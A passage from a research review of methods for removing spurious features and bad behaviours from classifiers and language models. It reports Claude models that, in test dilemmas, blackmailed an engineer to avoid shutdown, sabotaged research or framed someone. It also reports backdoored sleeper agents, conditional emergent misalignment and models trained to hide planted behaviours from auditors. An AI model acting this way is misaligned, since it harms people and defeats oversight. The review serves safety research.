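| After erasure and refitting | 78.1% | 0.158 |

Refitting the classifier on the erased representations raised accuracy by 0.8 points but also undid about two thirds of the reduction in the gap. A developer using accuracy to choose between the classifiers in the last two rows would have picked the more biased one.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that some difference of this kind is unavoidable when the feature and the label are correlated. In that case, a linear score that carries information about the label cannot have the same average for both values of the feature both overall and within each class.

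In their X-ray data, for example, 88% of images with a chest drain show a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of images without one. A score that averages 1 for patients with a pneumothorax and 0 for the rest, whether or not they have a drain, would average 0.88 for images with a drain and 0.11 for images without. LEACE forces these two averages to be equal. If the score still averages 1 higher for patients with a pneumothorax in both groups, then patients with a drain must score 0.77 lower on average than patients with the same diagnosis and no drain. The erasure has produced a new association with drains, in the opposite direction.

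He and colleagues found that drains remained detectable among patients with the same diagnosis after LEACE. Two common checks would have missed this. A linear probe trained and tested on the data used to fit LEACE has an AUC of exactly 0.5, whatever its AUC on new data. A probe given only the erased representations predicted drains worse than the diagnosis alone does. He and colleagues propose a version of LEACE that removes the feature within each class. This version recovered most of the accuracy on pneumothorax that ordinary LEACE had lost, though it too removes only linear information.

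### Switching off features that a person judges irrelevant

LEACE needs labels for the feature it erases. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, introduced a method that doesn't, Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming (SHIFT). They trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to predict profession from biographies in Bias in Bios. They used only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. Methods that give more weight to conflicting groups can't help here, because the training data had no female professors or male nurses.

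SHIFT uses sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to rewrite an activation *a* as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

*a* = Σ *f*ᵢ*v*ᵢ + *b* + ε

Each *v*ᵢ is a fixed direction that represents one feature, and *f*ᵢ is how strongly that feature is active. The term *b* is the same for every input, and ε is the error, the part of the activation that the dictionary does not capture. Training penalises both the error and the total activity of the features, so most of the *f*ᵢ are zero on any given input. The dictionary had 64 times as many features as the activation had numbers. People rated these features as much easier to interpret than individual neurons.

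The method has four steps:

1. For each feature, estimate how much the classifier's loss on the training data would change if *f*ᵢ were zero. Running the model again for every feature would take too long, so gradients provide an approximation.
2. Have a person look at the texts that activate each influential feature most strongly, and at the words it makes the model more likely to predict, and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
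3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same biased data with those features still off.

The first step matters because a feature that people can interpret may not affect the model's behaviour, as *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) points out. Marks and colleagues found 67 influential features and judged 55 of them irrelevant, including some that promote female-associated words in biographies of women.

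The test data were balanced, with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. Gender accuracy in the table is how often the answer matches the person's gender, counting "nurse" as female and "professor" as male, so 50% is ideal. Concept bottleneck probing is an alternative method that classifies a text by how close its activations are to a list of concepts. Two other comparisons had an unfair advantage because they used the balanced data to choose the 55 features or neurons that contributed most to gender accuracy. The oracle is a classifier trained on balanced data.

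| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group | Aligned groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% | 99.3% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% | 93.4% |
| 55 neurons, chosen on balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% | 98.7% |
| 55 features, chosen on balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% | 92.8% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 92.5% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% | 95.1% |
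| Oracle | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% | 92.4% |

The last column follows from the first two. For male professors and female nurses, an answer that matches the profession also matches the gender. For the other two groups, an answer matches one or the other but never both. Because the groups are equal in size,

accuracy on aligned groups = profession accuracy + gender accuracy − 50%

group gap = 2 × gender accuracy − 100%

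SHIFT therefore cut the group gap from 74.8 points to 8, and retraining cut it to 4. The last column shows roughly what an ordinary held-out test would have reported, since held-out data from the same source would contain only the aligned groups. By that measure, SHIFT made the classifier worse, lowering accuracy from about 99% to 92.5%, and even after retraining, accuracy was four points below the original.

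### What the Bias in Bios result shows

A critic reran the experiment and argued in a research forum post that Bias in Bios is too easy to show that SHIFT is useful. The critic deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the biased training texts and trained an ordinary classifier on the remaining text. Its accuracy was 93.7% on balanced data and 89.2% on the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. However, this classifier used an earlier layer of Pythia-70M than Marks and colleagues did, and deleting words gave only 86.5% on their layer.

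The critic also found that SHIFT itself depended heavily on features of individual words. Ten of the 55 features came from the start of the network, before it combines words with their context. Switching off only those ten gave 85.6% accuracy overall and 72.3% on the worst group, while switching off only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%.

In reply, a commenter agreed that SHIFT had not beaten the simpler method, but said that whether SHIFT works as intended is a separate question. The classifier did not relearn gender when it was retrained. Its gender accuracy fell from 54.0% to 52.0%, even though gender still predicted the training labels perfectly. This is better evidence of removal than a single score after the edit, because retraining could have restored the classifier's use of gender if the edit had left enough of that information behind. The refitted classifier in the LEACE experiment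 did much worse on a similar test.

The same reply conceded that SHIFT may have worked here only because it amounted to deleting gendered words. If so, it would probably fail wherever word deletion fails, for instance on a feature that depends on the meaning of a whole passage. The results with the ten word features left on are weak evidence that SHIFT can do more than delete words. SHIFT can also reveal a spurious feature nobody had thought of, whereas someone has to know about gender before deleting the pronouns. Accuracy doesn't measure this advantage.

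Neither side relied on the internal evidence alone. SHIFT makes its edit without balanced data, but Marks and colleagues needed balanced data to learn that the edit had worked. Without it, they would have known only that a person had judged 55 features irrelevant and that those features were now off. They would not have known whether gender was still represented in the other 12 features or in the 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations that the dictionary missed. In a case like this, balanced accuracy shows that the edit worked, and internal evidence adds a reason to expect the result to hold on new kinds of input.

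### Reducing a bias without removing the knowledge

Erasing gender completely would be a poor fix for a language model that sometimes has good reason to use it. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, tested whether researchers can reduce stereotypes in Gemma-2-9B, a language model, while it still recognises which names are typical of a gender or race. They asked the model to attach a gender, race or level of education to lists of names or professions. For professions, they measured bias as the distance between the model's answers *P* and a reference distribution *R*:

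KL = Σ *P*(*c*) log(*P*(*c*)/*R*(*c*))

The reference for gender and race gives every category an equal share, while the reference for education comes from US labour statistics. A model that answered at random would score well on the gender and race measures, so the researchers also needed the test on names.

They switched off up to 100 sparse-autoencoder features per layer, chosen either by attribution (how much a feature affects the answer) or by correlation (how closely its activity follows the demographic label).

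| Features switched off | Change in bias | Change in accuracy on names |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, by attribution | −6.1% | +0.8% |
| Race, by attribution | −34.2% | −2.1% |
| Education, by attribution | +75.5% | not compared |
| Education, by correlation | −30.7% | not compared |

The race result is fairly good evidence that a model can keep the knowledge and lose some of the stereotype. The gender result is much weaker. If the model called a profession female 90% of the time, a 6% fall in this measure would bring that down to only about 89%.

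The education edit backfired. With the attribution features off, the model answered "Bachelor's" for many professions regardless of what they require. Those features apparently helped it tell professions apart, so without them it fell back on a common answer. Even the race edit moved some of the bias to other professions. Answers became more balanced for engineers and developers but more skewed for janitors and carpenters, which the average does not show.

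In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026) applied a similar edit to image networks. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the features just before the last layer, found the 1% of its units that correlated most with the spurious feature, and set them to zero. They left the original network's weights unchanged. They tested the edit on Waterbirds and ISIC, a collection of skin-lesion photographs with coloured patches like those described earlier. The table gives worst-group accuracy with only 25 labelled images per group, and includes last-layer retraining (DFR) for comparison.

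| Dataset and network | Before | Units switched off | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC, ResNet50 | 33.5% | 74.9% | 20.6% |
| ISIC, AlexNet | 38.6% | 52.8% | 47.0% |
| Waterbirds, ResNet50 | 67.9% | 83.3% | 78.4% |
| Waterbirds, AlexNet | 20.2% | 41.2% | 58.4% |

Switching off units did better in three of the four cases, mainly because it needs few labels. With 200 labelled images per group, DFR reached 73.0% in the first row and overtook switching off units on ISIC with AlexNet.

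When Ahsan and colleagues switched off more and more units in ResNet50 on Waterbirds, accuracy rose quickly, then stayed level until more than 70% were off. They take this as a sign that the spurious and core features are well separated. It could also mean that the network has enough spare capacity that switching off many different sets of units would do little harm. Switching off the same number of random units would help decide between these explanations, as the random directions did for LEACE.

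### Saliency maps and features nobody suspects

Most developers who look inside an image model start with a heatmap, also called a saliency map. The simplest kind computes, for each pixel,

∂(score for the chosen class) / ∂(brightness of the pixel)

A basic saliency map shows each pixel's gradient, which is how fast the model's score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Single gradients are noisy, so SmoothGrad averages them over many copies of the image with random noise added. Integrated gradients averages them over steps as the image fades in from a blank one. Guided backpropagation discards negative signals as it works back through the network. None of these methods removes an object and checks the model's new answer, so their maps suggest what the model relies on but don't test it.

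Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether such maps would alert a developer to a spurious feature they didn't already suspect. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of a single class. The tasks were estimating bone age from hand X-rays, grading arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognising dog breeds.

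To check which models relied on the signal, the researchers added it to images that a model had put in other classes and counted how often the model's answer changed to the planted class. They called a model spurious if this happened more than 85% of the time and normal if it happened less than 10% of the time. They judged the explanations against this counterfactual test.

They then ran both kinds of model on images with the tag and measured how closely each saliency map matched an ideal map that highlights only the tag. On their scale, two unrelated images score close to 0 and identical ones score 1. Each cell gives the spurious model's score, then the normal model's.

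| Method | Bone age | Knee | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The maps highlight the tag when a model relies on it, but they highlight it almost as much when a model doesn't. For dog breeds, the plain gradient map matched the tag slightly better in the normal model than in the one that relied on the tag. A developer who saw the tag highlighted after a fix could easily but wrongly conclude that the fix had failed. None of the methods reliably showed that a model relied on the blurred background.

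Adebayo and colleagues also compared the two models' maps on images without the tag, the only images a developer might think to inspect. For bone age, the similarity was between 0.35 and 0.39 for three methods and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. The researchers count values below 0.4 as weak similarity, so the maps from those three methods did differ. But a developer would find that difference hard to use, because they rarely have a normal model for comparison and these images don't contain the tag.

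The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants knew that the model might rely on a spurious signal. The table gives median ratings for models that relied on such a signal. TCAV measures how sensitive a model's answers are to a concept that the user defines with example images, and influence functions rank the training images that most affected an answer.

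| Explanation | Not told of possible signals | Told |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people a little more cautious, but only those who saw TCAV and knew what to look for rejected the spurious models. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may be effective even for unknown signals. Explanations can also reveal something nobody suspected. Lapuschkin and colleagues found the blue padding by clustering heatmaps, although inspecting the maps by hand had not been enough.

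### Comparing explanations across models

Achara and colleagues turned saliency maps into a statistical test, called OSCAR, which needs no one to look at individual maps. It compares the model under test with two others: one trained to do the same task on balanced data, and one trained to predict the suspected attribute, such as gender. OSCAR divides every image into regions, ranks the regions by importance to each model, and takes the median rank over the test set. It then asks whether the tested model and the attribute model favour the same regions, beyond what the balanced model's ranking would explain. This is a partial correlation:

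ρ = corr(*e*(tested), *e*(attribute))

Here *e* is a model's ranking minus the part that the balanced model's ranking predicts. This correction matters because two models can rely on the same region for different reasons. For example, a hair-colour model and a gender model might both rely on the hair.

With strongly skewed training data, ρ was between 0.85 and 0.97 on CelebA, between 0.76 and 0.92 on the chest X-rays, and 0.89 on the brain scans. As the researchers added more conflicting examples to the training data, ρ fell towards zero on the X-rays and below zero on CelebA, while worst-group accuracy rose. The probe results in the first table barely changed on CelebA as the training data changed, so OSCAR seems to track use much better than the probes do. OSCAR's results were also stable when the researchers retrained the models with different random seeds.

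OSCAR measures only a correlation, so Achara and colleagues also tried an intervention. They used its map to turn down the network's features in regions linked to gender and turn up features in regions linked to the task. For ResNet50 on CelebA, this raised worst-group accuracy from 20.8% to 74.8%, while shuffled versions of the map left it at 21.1% on average. The shuffled control makes it much more likely that OSCAR had found the right regions. On chest X-rays, the same intervention raised ResNet50's worst-group accuracy by only four points and lowered InceptionV3's by one, perhaps because signs of sex are spread across the whole image.

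OSCAR needs labels for the attribute, so it can test only a feature that someone already suspects, and its results therefore don't overturn Adebayo and colleagues' finding. It also needs images aligned so that a given region shows the same thing in each, and it could miss reliance that occurs only in a small subset of patients. Group accuracy needs the same labels, but OSCAR also shows where in the image the model relies on the attribute. A developer who learns that a hair-colour model is using the lower part of the face has a specific feature to edit in a counterfactual test.

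## Behaviours trained out of language models that return

In a language model, a hidden flaw is usually a behaviour, such as giving harmful advice. Developers measure how often the model shows the behaviour on a fixed set of test prompts. A lower rate after a fix does not establish that the behaviour is gone, because the rate covers only the conditions in those prompts. Inferring from held-out accuracy that a flaw was removed has the same weakness.

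Suppose a behaviour appears in a fraction *b* of answers when the prompt contains a certain cue, and never otherwise. If a fraction *q* of the test prompts contain the cue, then

measured rate = *q* × *b*

If the model gives bad answers to 25% of prompts that contain the cue (*b* = 25%), and one test prompt in 100 contains it, the measured rate is 0.25%, or two bad answers in 800. If no test prompt contains the cue, the measured rate is zero whatever *b* is, and adding more prompts of the same kind won't change that. When a test of *n* prompts finds no failures, the upper limit of 3/*n* on the failure rate applies only to prompts like those in the test set.

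In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues deliberately built models that appeared safe in ordinary contexts but behaved harmfully when a trigger was present. The models kept this behaviour through safety training.

### A cue that the usual questions leave out

Cue-dependent behaviour can also arise without anyone planting a trigger. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour also misbehaves in unrelated ways. For example, models trained to write insecure code without warning the user may also lie about facts or give dangerous medical advice. Researchers usually test for this with eight open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly, and have another model judge the answers.

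Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested several common fixes, including diluting the bad training data with ordinary helpful conversations. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on such mixtures and asked them the eight questions twice, once normally and once with instructions to format the answer like code, a format resembling the insecure-code examples.

| Model and share of insecure code | Misaligned answers, normal questions | Misaligned answers, code format |
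|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

A GPT-4o trained on 90% insecure code gives almost no misaligned answers to the normal questions. The format alone can't explain the misaligned answers in the right-hand column, because the original GPT-4o gave none in that format.

The cue can also be a topic. The researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions. When they changed a question about boredom on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

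Training on helpful conversations after the insecure code worked much better than mixing the two. After 10,000 such conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time in the code format, or about ten answers in 2,400. This was still ten times the rate without the format. A developer might reasonably consider the fix a success, but it had not removed the behaviour completely.

### Removal, durability and general ability

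A behaviour can also return after further training, which people often do on models whose weights are public. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, judged fixes by how far the behaviour falls immediately, how much of it returns after further training, and how well the model keeps its general abilities.

They planted two behaviours, one narrow and one broad. For the narrow one, they trained models on multiple-choice questions, most of which came with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a professor had endorsed it. The training answers followed the hint. The exploit rate, a counterfactual test like those described earlier, is the share of questions that the model gets right without the hint but changes to the planted wrong answer when the hint is present. Training raised the rate from 26.1% to 70.3% in GPT-OSS-20B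 and from 19.8% to 71.9% in the smaller Qwen3-4B. The broad behaviour was emergent misalignment, produced by training on insecure code. After that training, 29.5% of GPT-OSS-20B's answers were misaligned.

The main methods for suppressing these behaviours were:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on good answers. For the hints, these were correct solutions to questions that contained a misleading hint.
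- Gradient ascent makes the bad answers less likely, while further training on ordinary answers tries to limit the damage.
- GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation, samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces the better ones.
- Prefix-SFT cuts off bad answers partway through and trains the model to continue with a fixed correction.
- PEARL, the researchers' own method, adds these cut-off answers to GRPO. The model writes several continuations of each, and training reinforces the better ones.

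PEARL's rationale is that a model that already behaves well rarely starts a bad answer, so ordinary GRPO gives it little practice at recovering from one. The table shows the results for hints in GPT-OSS-20B.

| Method | Exploit rate after the fix | After 2,000 more cheating examples | After 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples | Accuracy without hints, after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.9% | 35.5% | 11.1% | 57.2% |
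| Prefix-SFT | 8.4% | 35.4% | not compared | 56.8% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 36.3% | 12.4% | 56.1% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 21.8% | 4.1% | 58.7% |

Here the method with the best immediate result was also the most durable, but among the other three, the immediate result barely predicted durability. The differences after the fix are also small in absolute terms. The test had 200 questions, and the PEARL model got about 117 right without a hint, so an exploit rate of 2% means two or three questions.

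The exploit rate roughly doubled after training on unrelated reasoning problems, which contained no examples of cheating. The fix may have only suppressed the planted behaviour. But the original model already followed hints 26.1% of the time, so some of the rise could be a drift back towards its original behaviour.

Gradient ascent gave the lowest exploit rate on Qwen3-4B, 0.6%, but the model then answered only 0.7% of questions correctly when hints were present. It had stopped following hints because it had mostly stopped giving sensible answers. GRPO after a short round of supervised fine-tuning had an exploit rate of 1.3%, slightly lower than PEARL's 1.6%, but its accuracy without hints was 40.8%, compared with PEARL's 49.7%.

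GRPO without that first round failed completely on Qwen3-4B, with an exploit rate of 74.8%. GRPO scores an answer with reward *r* by comparing it with the other answers to the same prompt:

(*r* − *μ*)/*σ*

Here *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If every sampled answer follows the hint, all the rewards are equal and the method has nothing to reinforce. A short round of SFT helps because some of the sampled answers are then good.

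The results for Qwen3-4B also show that the method that works best at first may not stay ahead. PEARL started with a lower exploit rate than SFT (1.6% against 3.9%). After 500 more cheating examples, both were at about 7.5%, and after 2,000, SFT had the lower rate. He et al. suggest that SFT's effect lasted longer because its training examples targeted the hints directly.

The broad behaviour had no known cue, so the researchers couldn't target it in this way. They used general safety data instead, and measured misalignment on the usual eight questions and on 48 others that they had kept out of training. In this table, GRPO and PEARL both start with a short round of SFT.

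| Method | Eight questions, after the fix | After 18,000 more insecure-code examples | 48 questions, after the fix | After 18,000 more insecure-code examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 3.8% | 14.8% | 4.7% | 10.4% |
| Prefix-SFT | 1.6% | 12.5% | 1.2% | 12.5% |
| GRPO | 3.2% | 6.3% | 3.1% | 5.9% |
| PEARL | 1.0% | 1.7% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Original model, never misaligned | 1.5% | 26.5% | not compared | not compared |

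On the 48 questions, Prefix-SFT had the lowest rate after the fix but the highest after retraining, so a choice based on the immediate result would have favoured the least durable of the four methods. PEARL kept the rate low throughout. Its reward came from the same model that judged the test answers, so the trained model might have learned to score well with that judge in particular, but three other judges also gave it rates below 1.5%. PEARL also used more sampled answers than GRPO. When both used the same number, the rate after retraining on the extra insecure code was 1.5% for GRPO and 0.1% for PEARL.

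The original model, in the last row, had no planted behaviour to bring back, yet training on the same insecure code raised its rate to 26.5%. A rise after retraining on bad examples therefore doesn't prove that the old behaviour was still in the weights, since a clean model would learn it too. By this comparison, even SFT left the model more resistant to such training than the original. Training on unrelated data is a fairer test of whether the old behaviour remains. The broad behaviour did not return in that test, and the SFT model's rate fell from 3.6% to 0.9%.

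### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting is meant to prevent an unwanted behaviour from spreading. Developers add an instruction asking for the behaviour to the training examples, then leave the instruction out when people use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, suggest that it works because the instruction makes examples of the behaviour less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less.

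In a simple experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on answers to maths problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training examples included an instruction to speak Spanish, the model learned to use capitals often but still replied in English. Training with an instruction that described the assistant as malicious nearly eliminated the emergent misalignment caused by three datasets, while the models still learned the narrow behaviours in the data.

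*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports a similar benefit in three smaller models. A strong inoculation prompt lowered emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%, and some of the reduction remained even when the prompt was present at test time.

The risk of inoculation is that the model learns the behaviour together with the instruction. Tan and colleagues found that several other instructions could still bring out misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues measured this effect in GPT-4.1 models trained on data that gave them the persona of Adolf Hitler. Without inoculation, the models gave his name as their own in 31% of answers to a question in the training format. After inoculation, seven of ten models did so at most 1% of the time when the inoculation instruction was absent. When it was present, the nine models in which inoculation had worked did so nearly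 every time.

Their later experiments used training closer to what AI companies do. Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own answers. When GPT-4.1 trained on its own wrong answers to trivia questions instead of another model's, misalignment with the instruction present fell from 21.6% to 11.6%. Misalignment disappeared under the two similarly worded instructions the researchers tested, but not every model showed this benefit.

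Test prompts that look similar to the training instruction are not always the ones that matter. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, measured similarity inside the model instead. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 on bad advice with an inoculation prompt. The smaller models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without instructions, and 48.1% with the training instruction. The researchers then tried a range of other instructions and recorded the model's activations, *h*, just before it began to answer. They compared these with *m*, the average activations on the training examples:

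similarity = (*h* · *m*) / (|*h*| |*m*|)

This measure is the cosine of the angle between the two, which equals 1 when they point in the same direction. The table compares how well this measure and a standard measure of similarity in meaning ranked the instructions by how often the behaviour returned. A rank correlation of 1 would be a perfect ordering. The second behaviour was writing in capital letters.

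| Behaviour and model | Internal similarity | Textual similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment, 14 billion parameters | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters, 7 billion parameters | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters, 14 billion parameters | 0.92 | −0.19 |

A developer who picked test prompts by their wording would do reasonably well for misalignment but no better than chance for capitals. The internal measure could help developers decide which conditions to test, but the evidence for it is only a correlation in one family of models. As with probes, this doesn't show that the activations cause the behaviour.

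Part of inoculation's apparent success may come from changing the prompt between training and testing. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, trained models with irrelevant instructions, such as a fact about Venus. In several experiments, what the models had learned then showed up less strongly in tests without the instruction. Real inoculation prompts often suppressed the wanted behaviour along with the unwanted one, and using thousands of rewordings of the inoculation prompt usually brought back both. Riché and Warncke could not determine how much of the effect came from the change of prompt. They had one training run per condition, and in the Spanish experiment irrelevant instructions had the opposite effect.

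As a partial remedy, *Don't Inoculate Everything* proposes setting aside a small clean part of the data and training on it with ordinary prompts. The aim is to narrow the range of cues that bring the unwanted behaviour back while keeping the wanted behaviour.

A flawed behaviour can also become less frequent without correct answers replacing it. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* tested models that agree with users' false claims about greatest common divisors. With the inoculation prompt placed after the user's message, agreement fell by 20.9 points on average, which would look like a large improvement on a test that counted only agreement. But the models corrected the user in fewer than 0.6% of answers under every condition. Instead, they refused, gave no usable answer, or appeared to disagree while keeping the user's mistake.

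### Training on cases like the test

AI companies face the same problem when they fix a behaviour their own tests found. In fictional dilemmas, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes took harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to train this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4. The table gives the average rate of harmful actions across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

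| Added training data | Size, in tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind, with the AI also discussing its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same, with the AI discussing its values | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Conversations advising users on ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

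The models in the last two rows scored about the same on the test but differed on a separate automated audit, which covers a much broader range of situations. Training on dilemmas similar to the test's did not reduce misalignment on the audit. The model trained on advice did best on the audit's overall measure of misaligned behaviour. In its training conversations, the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice, so its low test score couldn't have come from learning the test's format.

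Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on cases like the test makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. A low score after such training may only mean that the model has learned how to act in that kind of scenario. They report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Those models differ in many other ways, so the experiments on Sonnet 4 are better evidence.

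In a separate experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave) and stories about well-behaved AIs also lowered the blackmail rate, from 65% to 19%, though neither the documents nor the stories were specifically about blackmail. In further experiments, the improvement from the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

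This is good evidence that some fixes generalise beyond the cases used in training, though the audit also covers a limited set of situations. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the dilemma tests, but Kutasov and colleagues say this doesn't guarantee safety beyond their current tests.

### Measuring how often an audit misses a flaw

An audit that finds no flaw is more informative if developers know how often the same audit finds a flaw that is there. They can measure this with positive controls, which are models with a deliberately planted behaviour. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B for *AuditBench*. Each has one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests. The researchers planted each behaviour in some models with example conversations and in others with documents describing it, and used two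 methods to train the models not to admit to it.

Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as an investigator, then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The researchers counted a run as a success if any of the ten was right. With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. With the best extra tool, which had another model write many opening passages for the questioned model to continue as plain text, it succeeded in 58.0%.

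The miss rate determines how much a clean audit should reassure a developer. Let *p* be the probability of a flaw before the audit and *m* the chance that the audit misses it. If the audit never raises a false alarm, then

probability of a flaw after a clean audit = *pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *p*)

If the probability of a flaw starts at 50%, a clean result from the ordinary audit lowers it to 39%, and a clean result with the best tool lowers it to 30%. The assumption about false alarms is generous, because an investigator that always makes ten guesses will usually get some wrong.

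Repeating the audit helps less than these averages suggest, because the misses are concentrated in certain behaviours. With ordinary chat, the investigator found excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but in one type of model it found hostility to AI regulation in only 1 of 16. At that rate, ten runs would all miss the behaviour about half the time, compared with about 1% of the time if each run had an independent 35.5% chance of success.

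Hostility to regulation appeared only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. Giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers also depended on a cue, and ordinary chat rarely revealed it. When a tool made the models write the user's side of the conversation, they wrote users who said they worked at Anthropic. This clue led the investigator to the positive-feedback behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one type of model and 14 of 16 on another.

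The main objection to such benchmarks is that planted flaws may differ from natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, interpretable part of a model's internal representations, so the behaviours they planted may be easier to find than flaws that emerge more diffusely in ordinary training. If so, real audits miss more flaws than these figures suggest. Experiments on suppression raise the same concern, because researchers have usually added the behaviour shortly before trying to remove it.

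Planted flaws could also be harder to find than natural ones, because the researchers trained their models not to admit to their behaviours, which developers wouldn't normally do. A more capable investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5 would probably find more. Average success across tools depended on how the researchers planted and hid the behaviour, ranging from 51.3% for the easiest type of model to 22.2% for the hardest. Nobody knows which type is most like a model with a natural flaw, so Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing audit tools on several types.
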